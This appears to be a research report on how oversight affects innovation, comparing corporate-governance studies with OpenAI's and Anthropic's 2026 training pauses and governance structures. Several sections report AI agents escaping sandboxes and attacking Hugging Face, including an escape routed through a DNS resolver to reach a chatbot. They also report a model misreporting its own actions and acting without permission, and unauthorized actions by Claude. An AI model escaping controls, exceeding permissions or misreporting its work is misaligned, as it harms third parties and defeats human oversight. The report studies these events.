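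OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. This makes the rules less of a competitive disadvantage, but it also makes them weakest when competitors are careless.

### Elon Musk's bid

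On February 10, 2025, a group of investors led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, was suing to stop its restructuring, and owned a competitor, xAI. The board unanimously rejected the offer four days later. Hostile bids for leading AI developers are rare, and this one had almost no chance of succeeding without the directors' consent.

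A bidder for an ordinary company can bypass the board by offering to buy shares directly from shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and OpenAI's directors chose their own successors, so Musk had no votes to buy. A poison pill gives a board less protection than this structure, since shareholders can still elect new directors who will remove it.

The directors also had no duty to take the highest price, because the *Revlon* rule protects shareholders and OpenAI's directors owed their duty to a charitable mission. They could argue that selling to a competitor would harm that mission, whatever the price.

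The bid may still have affected the terms of the restructuring. A charity that gives up assets should receive fair value for them, and Musk had put a public price on the nonprofit's control. When OpenAI restructured eight months later, the Foundation received shares worth about $130 billion. The attorneys general might have insisted on a large stake anyway, so it is hard to say how much the bid contributed.

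After the bid, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to deter hostile buyers. The Foundation's right to appoint directors now has that effect, because a buyer could acquire the other 74% of the shares and still be unable to appoint a director.

In Stein's model, the threat of a takeover makes managers short-sighted. The chance of a takeover at OpenAI is close to zero, so Musk's bid provides little evidence about how takeover pressure affects AI research. It is also a poor example of a bid that disciplines slack managers. Musk's lawyers offered to withdraw it if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, so he was trying to block the restructuring at least as much as to improve how OpenAI was run.

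### The stops in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, thousands of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of their sandbox, a test environment walled off from other systems. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI discovered the attack on July 20 and shut it down.

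*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published on August 18, 2026, describes what the company stopped. OpenAI first halted the use of frontier models on its research computers for any job that could run code or reach the internet. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly and then reviewed each job separately. In late July it also began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success.

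OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, and the company gave no date for starting it. The reported two-week pause therefore leaves out what could be the longest delay. Smaller training runs and tests continued, as did other research and product work, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI slowed its next major model, Astra, over a different concern. On August 7 the company said that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, and it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security standards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the Preparedness Framework required this. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

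OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, confirmed the rating. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra later that month. Less than two months passed between the first warning and the release, but ordinary testing would have taken part of that time anyway.

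### The September pause and the canceled model

On September 20, an agent working on an information-search task got around the new controls. It could not reach a search engine directly, but it had access to a DNS resolver, a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. It used the resolver to send questions to a public chatbot.

The Chinese newspaper 北京商报 reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it within another three. OpenAI paused training, evaluation and all tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, from September 20 to October 1, and did not affect ChatGPT or the service that other companies use to build on OpenAI's models.

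OpenAI also abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned to start a new one with more measures to keep the model on task. The reward system had already penalized such escapes. Some of the time and computing power used for the old run was presumably wasted, so the full setback may have been larger than 11 days.

On September 28, during the pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Zeff reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) that Astra completed difficult tasks without help more often than OpenAI's earlier models and wrote better.

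The model had become less safe in two respects. It was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had and hadn't taken, and it would continue a task without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

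| Stop | Length | Cause | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks from late July | Mainly the Hugging Face attack | Smaller training runs, other research, products |
| Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 18 | The attack and Astra's hacking ability | Smaller runs to test safeguards |
| Some work on Astra | From August 7; model released in September | Review under the framework | Work that met the new security standard |
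| Training and evaluation of the most capable models | September 20 to October 1 | Escape through the DNS resolver | ChatGPT and other released products |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanent; successor released in November | Tests before release | Development of later models |

### Delay to customers and delay to research

The September pause and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra overlapped but had almost opposite effects. The pause stopped research on OpenAI's best models while customers kept receiving new ones. OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the week before September 29, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). That launch fell within the pause, so a count of new products in September would not have shown the interruption to research.

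Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra kept a finished model from customers, but OpenAI still had that more capable model and could use what it had learned to build the next one. Customers who would have received an improved model in October waited until November, a delay of between a few days and two months. They then received a later version, so the delay may overstate what they lost.

The device makers that Galasso and Luo studied also held back products during long lawsuits but kept inventing. The parallel is imperfect because withholding a model can reduce the money and feedback a developer has for its next one, though that loss is likely to be small over a month or so.

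The slowdown of Astra affected both research and release. OpenAI had to move many research jobs to more secure computers before they could resume. It moved safety research first, so capability research probably resumed later, though OpenAI did not say how much later.

Monitoring continues to use computing power after a pause ends. In August, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used in generating their output. If a developer used half of its computing power for monitored work, monitoring would add about 10% to its total computing needs. Over several years, that could slow research more than a two-week pause would, unless monitoring comes to need less computing power.

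### Incidents and planned reviews

Security failures caused the two training pauses, while planned reviews slowed Astra and stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, so it would be misleading to attribute all four simply to oversight. OpenAI might not have needed the first pause if its sandboxes had held in July, in which case weak security delayed its research.

OpenAI resisted this description, stressing in August that its new measures were part of a broader tightening as its models improved and not simply a reaction to the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Some of the security work might therefore have been necessary, and might have delayed research, even without the attack. But the attack probably forced OpenAI to do it sooner and all at once.

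Boeing's long grounding is strong evidence that preventing accidents can save time, but the argument is weaker for OpenAI, whose pauses were much shorter, at about 25 days in total. An extra five-day review would have saved time on average only if it lowered the chance of losing those 25 days by more than 20 percentage points. For Boeing's 20-month grounding, a reduction of one point would have been enough to justify a review of the same length.

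This calculation leaves out the hold on OpenAI's largest run, the training run OpenAI abandoned, and the harm to other people. OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of incidents in which its agents acted without authorization on the internet, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. The case for prevention at OpenAI depends more on these harms than on saving research time.

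Planned reviews have since become a larger part of OpenAI's process. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI argued that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The proposal would move review from finished models to the training that creates them, where it is more likely to prevent an escape but could also slow capability progress more directly.

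OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, set out the new arrangements. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Frontier training runs without internet access, and OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If these controls work, OpenAI could respond to a future escape by stopping one job instead of all its frontier training. Such a selective stop should slow research the least, although a serious enough escape could still justify a general pause.

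### The outside assessors

In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organizations that would assess its work from inside the company. METR measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research tests models for deception. Transluce builds tools for investigating how models behave, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

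The agreements give the assessors access to information but no veto. The summer and autumn stops happened before the agreements, so the agreements can't explain them. The assessors' findings could affect research only if other people acted on them, for example if the safety committee halted a release or managers corrected a fault before it became expensive.

In September, Transluce reported evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20, as Kahn noted. OpenAI had not disclosed such an attempt in its report on the DNS escape. Outside investigators such as Transluce can be useful because a safety committee that hears only from managers could miss a problem like this.

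### The closest corporate finance case

OpenAI's control structure most resembles that of a young company with dual-class shares. Investors cannot replace OpenAI's directors, and a hostile buyer has no practical way to take control. OpenAI's rapid progress is not evidence that its protection from takeovers helped, and the same is true of inventive companies that go public with strong takeover defenses.

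Dual-class shares let founders defend their own plans with their votes, whereas OpenAI's structure lets the Foundation's directors overrule the founders. The directors tried to do this in 2023 and failed. Since then, managers appear to have made the main decisions to stop work. OpenAI's long August statement about its pauses does not mention the board or its safety committee. The 2026 stops are therefore better evidence about managers restraining themselves than about a board overruling them.

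None of the corporate finance studies covers stops like these. Boeing's grounding is closer, but it stopped deliveries while Boeing kept building aircraft. In September, OpenAI kept selling its models but could not improve them through further training.

### The pace OpenAI would otherwise have kept

OpenAI said that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company later proposed rules that would also bind its rivals, and said in the proposal that pausing was a competitive disadvantage. That is plausible, but the claim also supports OpenAI's argument for common rules, so a measurement would be better evidence.

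The length of a pause does not show how much it delayed a model, because the same public dates can fit different delays. Suppose a developer pauses training for 14 days and finishes its model on day 100. If training was the only thing holding the model back, it would have been ready on day 86 without the pause. If the model also depended on a data center that opened on day 100, the pause would have caused no delay. If engineers used the pause to find a fault that would have ruined the run, the model might have arrived later without it.

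OpenAI's frequent releases don't show whether safety oversight slowed its progress either. It launched three GPT-6 models in September and another in November, which is fast by ordinary standards, but it might have launched a stronger model sooner if its largest training run had gone ahead on time.

Comparing OpenAI with its competitors, as in a difference-in-differences study, would also be difficult. Anthropic had suspended some of its training after similar incidents that summer, so it would be a poor control. Competitors may have changed their plans in response to OpenAI's announcements. There are also so few frontier developers that one unusually good model from any of them could outweigh the effect of a two-week pause.

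OpenAI has decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. Slower improvement after July would be useful evidence, but perplexity mainly tracks the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The summer pause affected reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without improving its predictions of text. To estimate how much the pauses slowed progress, outsiders would also need task scores from before and after each pause, and the training schedule OpenAI had planned before July.

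## Anthropic from 2021 to 2026

Anthropic also slowed its own work in 2026, and its chief executive said no accident had prompted the longest delay. In November the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. A trust with no financial stake in the company now has the right to choose most of its directors, and the public has been able to buy its shares since November 2026. The patent studies did not examine companies like Anthropic, whose outside investors cannot control the board.

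### How the Trust elects directors

Anthropic considered its legal form, the public benefit corporation, too weak for a developer of powerful AI because it does not make directors answer to the public. In 2023 the company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single Class T share, which gives it the right to elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. The lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company on the design, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the Trust would gain this power over time. Anthropic said the Trust's appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when the Trust chose Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, as a director.

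The Trust soon lost that majority. In October 2026, one of its four board seats was empty, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. Until the Trust filled the seat, he could have settled any question that split the two groups.

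The Trust can stop company decisions, according to *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in the Swiss magazine *Bilanz*. Any such power probably works through the directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, according to the company's securities filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. To halt a release, Anthropic's trustees would have to persuade their directors or replace them, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt one itself.

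The trustees also depend on others to tell them what a model can do. In October the four serving trustees were the head of a global health organization, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought they looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

### Who can overrule the Trust

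Anthropic regarded the Trust as an experiment and allowed a large enough supermajority of stockholders to change it or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rises as the Trust gains power. loops found no such override in the charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

Before selling shares to the public, Anthropic divided its stock into five classes. The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

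| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | At most 49.9% of general votes |
| F | The seven co-founders, jointly | 50.1% of general votes, until fewer than three founders remain for 90 days |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors, with no expiry date |
| E | Employees other than co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |

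If the override counts general votes, public investors can never reach a supermajority without the founders, who could block any change on their own.

The founders may also be able to overrule the Trust with employees' help. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, one of the Trust's four directors holds a "designated" seat. When the Trust fills that seat, or removes its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can reject the choice and let employees decide.

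That seat could determine who controls the board. The founders' share elects three of the seven directors, so they need only one more vote for a majority. If employees sided with the founders on the designated seat, the Trust could freely choose only three directors. OpenAI's employees helped defeat its board in 2023 by threatening to leave, but Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote.

### Protection from takeovers

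A hostile buyer could acquire all of Anthropic's Class A shares and still be unable to elect any directors, so the takeover defenses described in the filing are stronger than a poison pill or a staggered board. Amazon also agreed to limit its stake to 12%, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

This removes the takeover pressure that Stein described, but investors can still affect a company that needs their money. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Although Google has no general vote, such a condition could give managers a reason to release a model sooner. Public investors can also refuse to buy more stock. That matters if Anthropic spends billions while asking for patience, as The Irish Times expected in *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*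 (2026).

### How going public affects research

Anthropic's initial public offering on November 19, 2026, raised $81 billion, the most on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Simply comparing a company's research before and after an offering could not show the offering's effect, because companies often go public just after a breakthrough, when their next inventions are likely to be less impressive.

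*Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein, 2015) compared US companies that completed an initial public offering with others that filed for one and then withdrew. The companies that withdrew may have been weaker, so Bernstein used movements in the Nasdaq index during the two months after each filing, because a falling market leads some companies to withdraw for reasons that have little to do with their research.

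Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of companies complete their offerings when the market rises after they file, and 70% do when it falls. Later patents average 9.2 citations among all companies that faced a rising market and 10.0 among all that faced a falling one. The 0.8 difference comes from the 20% of companies whose decision depended on the market, so the estimated effect of completing an offering for those companies is 0.8 / 0.2, or four fewer citations per patent.

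Bernstein found that going public reduced the average quality of a company's own patents, measured by citations, by about 40%, but did not significantly change their number. Skilled inventors became more likely to leave, and those who stayed produced less influential patents. The companies also hired new inventors and bought more technology from outside, often by acquiring other firms, so their own patents show only part of how going public affected their innovation.

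The method assumes that the market affects later research only through the decision to go public. In the example, if a fall in the market directly changed citations to later patents by 0.2, the estimate would be wrong by a full citation. Bernstein found no similar effect from market movements outside the two-month window, which makes such a direct effect less likely. The result applies mainly to companies whose offerings a weak market could stop. Many companies that withdrew were later acquired or went public.

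Other evidence is more favorable to public companies. Acharya and Xu (2017), in *Financial Dependence and Innovation*, found that in industries that rely heavily on outside finance, listed companies had more and better patents than private companies. In other industries they had no clear advantage. The study compares companies that chose to list with those that did not, so it is weaker evidence of cause than Bernstein's.

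### Which effects could reach Anthropic

Anthropic's managers should worry less about losing their jobs than managers at most newly listed companies. Bernstein found that patent quality fell less at newly listed companies where the chief executive also chaired the board and was presumably harder to replace. Investors cannot replace Anthropic's founders, and the trustees, who own no stock, have no financial reason to punish a weak quarter.

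The Trust does not stop researchers from leaving. Employees who can sell their shares depend less on their salaries, so Anthropic could lose people who are important to its progress after an offering. The offering could also make it easier for them to resign over safety. The effect may be smaller than at the companies Bernstein studied, because large private AI developers had already arranged share sales for their staff, as OpenAI did in 2023.

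Anthropic may find it easier than most companies to buy technology. Founders usually lose voting power when they issue new shares to pay for an acquisition, but Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes however many shares the company issues. Anthropic also needs an exceptional amount of outside money, with computing commitments that Mowshowitz put at roughly $800 billion. Acharya and Xu's result is therefore at least as relevant as Bernstein's. The offering could speed capability progress by paying for computers, even if Anthropic's own researchers became less inventive.

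### Withheld models and delayed training

In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organizations that would use it to secure their software, citing the model's hacking ability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

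On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Most customers had waited about two months for this level of ability. Like OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, the limits on Mythos Preview restricted customers' access but did not hold back the training of later models.

Anthropic's next restraint did affect training. Mills and Sabin (2026) reported on September 1, in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, that the company had paused some of its training after those actions. Like OpenAI's pauses that year, this was a response to incidents.

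The company then chose to delay its next run of pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend) and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

Anthropic continued smaller-scale research and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models.

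Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. The company called this an experiment. Amodei proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

AI models now do much of the work of building their successors. The 14-day waiting period matters because it briefly restricts this work, whereas a limit on release does not.

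### How a six-week delay could cost two or three days

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. On that view, the delay could use up about half of a three-month lead. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) used the group's model in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* to estimate a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, or about 6% of the six weeks.

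The main assumption is that research and development continue during the delay. Anthropic's researchers can keep testing new methods on smaller models, and the January run can use what they learn. Capability progress then slows only to the extent that it depends on the delayed model. Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because a company can release its next model six weeks late without falling six weeks behind in research.

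The estimate is the middle of a range of simulated outcomes, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. It also covers only the training delay. If moving staff to safety work slowed Anthropic's capability research by 2% for a year, that alone would add about a week of delay.

The same model gives larger effects for waiting periods. Gould and Bostock (2026) used it in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

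| Restraint | Milestone | Median or estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
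| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |

A wait has more effect because it recurs with each new model, which starts helping with research later and so delays the next one. The effect is still limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

These figures are based on more than Anthropic has promised. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement, which Lifland describes as generous. Anthropic's commitment covers models that advance the frontier, and the company could end the experiment. If Anthropic waited alone, a competitor could overtake it, and the frontier would then slow less than Anthropic did.

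Critics of Anthropic use the small estimates to argue that it is doing too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considered 14 days hopelessly inadequate, and Lifland would prefer a pause in AI research followed by an international agreement. The six weeks can still be useful even if they delay capabilities only slightly, because Anthropic can improve its security before there is a new model to steal. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic gives up very little progress by doing this.

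The estimates also weaken the objection that restraint must leave a developer far behind. They do not refute it, because nobody has been able to test the underlying model's assumptions against a real delay of this kind.

### Checking whether the delay was real

A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suspected that Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, in which case the pause would have involved no sacrifice. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Neither offered evidence about Anthropic's schedule.

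Anthropic has since published data that could help. On December 4, Kaplan (2026) released the company's record of pretraining loss, which OpenAI publishes as perplexity, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A real interruption might appear as a longer gap between improvements. But like OpenAI's data, the record misses gains from reinforcement learning, and developers could manipulate the measure, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) warned in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Someone who could see the training plans would be better able to tell whether an interruption was real.

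METR, an outside evaluator that also works inside OpenAI, may be able to see them. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. *An update on independent evaluators* compares them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. METR cannot stop training at either company.

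METR's October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

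METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

If risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, existing safeguards become less adequate with each more capable model. METR's findings support Amodei's decision to require better alignment and security before the next run, but he did not cite them as the reason, and the company might have made the same choice without them. The trustees could also use such findings.

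### Restraint and commercial interest

A leading company can profit from caution because it can accept rules that would be more expensive for smaller competitors, and because it also advertises how powerful its models are when it warns about them. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that critics had accused Anthropic of hype and of seeking regulation for its own benefit.

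In Amodei's account, Anthropic's responsible practices give it a commercial advantage by attracting many recruits, and competitors then copy those practices to attract staff. Investors also do not seem to have expected the November measures to cost the company much. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, which cites Reuters. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, especially for a stock listed less than two weeks earlier.

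Anthropic's securities filing gives more support to the critics. According to Mowshowitz, it treats using AI to build better AI as central to the company's business and describes slowing frontier development as something the whole industry must do together. Five weeks later, Amodei announced a delay that Anthropic had adopted alone, which went further than the filing had suggested. However, the delay's small estimated cost is consistent with a company that will restrain itself only while it can stay near the frontier.

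Amodei replies that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that it sometimes does so, but not always. Restraint can also improve safety whatever the motive. If caution attracts staff and customers, managers have a reason to continue it without pressure from the Trust. That reason disappears when caution becomes expensive, and Anthropic has not yet had to show whether the Trust's directors would then insist on it.

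## What the cases imply for AI developers

Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed their own work, but no comparison group shows how fast they would otherwise have moved. The studies of other companies have comparison groups, but most concern oversight on behalf of shareholders. The cases do not support a single estimate of how much oversight hinders companies, and their results conflict on whether it hinders them at all.

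| What changed | Who oversaw | What was punished or checked | Effect on quantity | Effect on breakthroughs | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States passed business combination laws | Hostile buyers, with less power | Low company value | About zero after corrections | No reliable effect | Weak |
| Shareholders narrowly voted to remove a takeover defense | Possible hostile buyers | Low share price | 47% fewer patents after a year | Citations per patent later fell about 15% | Moderate; few very close votes |
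| Hedge funds campaigned for changes | Activist shareholders | Unproductive spending | 15% more patents | Citations per patent rose by a similar amount | Moderate; funds chose their targets |
| Institutions owned 10 points more of the shares | Professional investors | Results, with some allowance for bad luck | 7% more citation-weighted patents | Not separately measured | Moderate |
| Exchanges required independent boards | Independent directors | Managers' decisions and accounts | 20–30% more patents | No clear change | Moderate |
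| Directors spent more time on monitoring | Independent directors | Executives' results, pay and accounts | Fewer patents | Fewer influential patents | Weak |
| Majority voting made directors easier to remove | Shareholders | Directors' records | 7% fewer patents | Exploratory patents fell 5% | Moderate |
| Universal demand laws made directors and managers harder to sue | Shareholders in court | Alleged breaches of duty | No clear change | Highly cited patents rose 3–4% | Weak; suits may not have fallen |
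| Constituency laws widened directors' discretion | Directors | Nothing new | From almost no change to 6% more patents | Citations per patent up to 6% higher | Weak |
| The press reported CT radiation overdoses | Regulators, hospitals, the press | Excess radiation | Radiation-control patents roughly doubled | Not measured | Moderate |
| Patients sued a supplier of implant materials | Courts | Injuries, even from other companies' designs | 36% fewer implant patents | Patents fell at every level of quality | Moderate |
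| A regulator grounded the 737 MAX | Aviation regulator | Unsafe design, after two crashes | 20 months without normal deliveries | Not measured | Clear for Boeing, weak as a general guide |
| OpenAI paused training in 2026 | Mainly managers | Security failures | About 25 days of pauses | Unknown | Weak; no comparison |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining | Managers | Alignment and security | Six weeks, with a modeled effect of two to three days | Unknown | A simulation |

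The largest losses come from two narrow groups, 233 shareholder votes and one branch of medicine. Changes that reached thousands of companies mostly raised or lowered patenting by 7% or less, and the main exception, the rule on independent boards, increased it by more. A moderate change in oversight is therefore more likely to have a small effect on research than to halve it.

There is less evidence on breakthroughs, since only a few studies counted highly cited patents separately. Such patents are so rare that a real change is easy to miss. This is a serious gap for AI, where one new method can matter more than many refinements.

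### When oversight costs research, and when it helps

Research suffered most when the people applying pressure were least able to judge it, both after the close shareholder votes and after the majority voting laws. Each result comes from splitting a sample in two, so some other difference between the two groups of companies could explain it. The hedge funds are an exception, since most had no special knowledge of their targets' technology.

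Expert overseers can discourage exploration if they punish honest failure. Research did well under institutional owners and after hedge fund campaigns, and in both cases chief executives, or their successors, had more secure jobs. But neither study varied job security on its own, so the best support for tolerating failure comes from Manso's theory and the laboratory experiment on pay.

The implant suppliers show the difference between checking a company's conduct and punishing it for bad outcomes. DuPont could be sued however carefully it ran its own factories, so it left the market. After Congress changed the law in 1998, suppliers could avoid liability by doing their own work properly, and implant patents recovered. This is one law in one industry, so it can't establish a general rule.

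An AI developer can protect its researchers in the same way only if it decides in advance what counts as a proper process. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most policies used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like a pause, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Researchers under such a policy can't know whether following it will protect their project.

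Developers could improve their rules without new science. A developer that matched the best of the 12 policies on every criterion would score 54%, and the gap between the best and the typical policy was widest in governance. The scores cover written commitments, which may differ from practice. They also predate the reviews that OpenAI introduced in November 2026.

Oversight can also save time by preventing accidents. OpenAI's two training pauses took up about 25 of the 153 days from July to November 2026, or 16%. If accidents continued at that rate and better controls halved the lost time, those controls could slow the affected training by about 8% without causing a net delay. Five months is too short to establish a rate, and the two pauses covered somewhat different work.

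Stopping research that works still has a downside under all of these conditions. In the earlier numerical example, a manager expects 3.0 from an exploratory project and 2.5 from a routine one, and turns to routine work once reviewers refuse more than about one success in six. If reviewers instead delay every success, and each delay reduces a success's value by 10%, the manager still expects 2.7 from the exploratory project and chooses it. Reviewers who send work back for changes should therefore discourage much less research than reviewers who refuse it, provided the delays are short enough to preserve most of the value.

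### Measuring capability without patents

Patents are a poor measure of what AI developers can do, partly because they take about two years to appear. If the trend that METR reported in November 2026 continued, the length of task that AI models can complete would double almost seven times in that time, roughly a hundredfold increase.

Developers also keep many of their most useful methods secret. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it did this to keep its secrets from speeding up competitors. A company with that concern has good reason not to publish the same methods in a patent.

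Tests of AI models are more direct, but they measure some abilities more than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train models intensively on such tasks, so the acceleration may not extend to other work. METR has added more open-ended tasks, including designing new tests of AI. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

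Gains on programming tests could therefore hide a loss of unfamiliar research, as patent counts may have done after the rule on independent boards.

### Computing power and AI labor

In the corporate studies, research is mainly the work of people whose incentives can change. AI progress also depends heavily on computing power to train models and run the experiments that lead to better methods, and developers increasingly use AI to do the research. How much a particular kind of oversight slows progress depends on which of these inputs is in short supply.

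In its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its AI research, although AI had automated some parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The new model had scored above the company's trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

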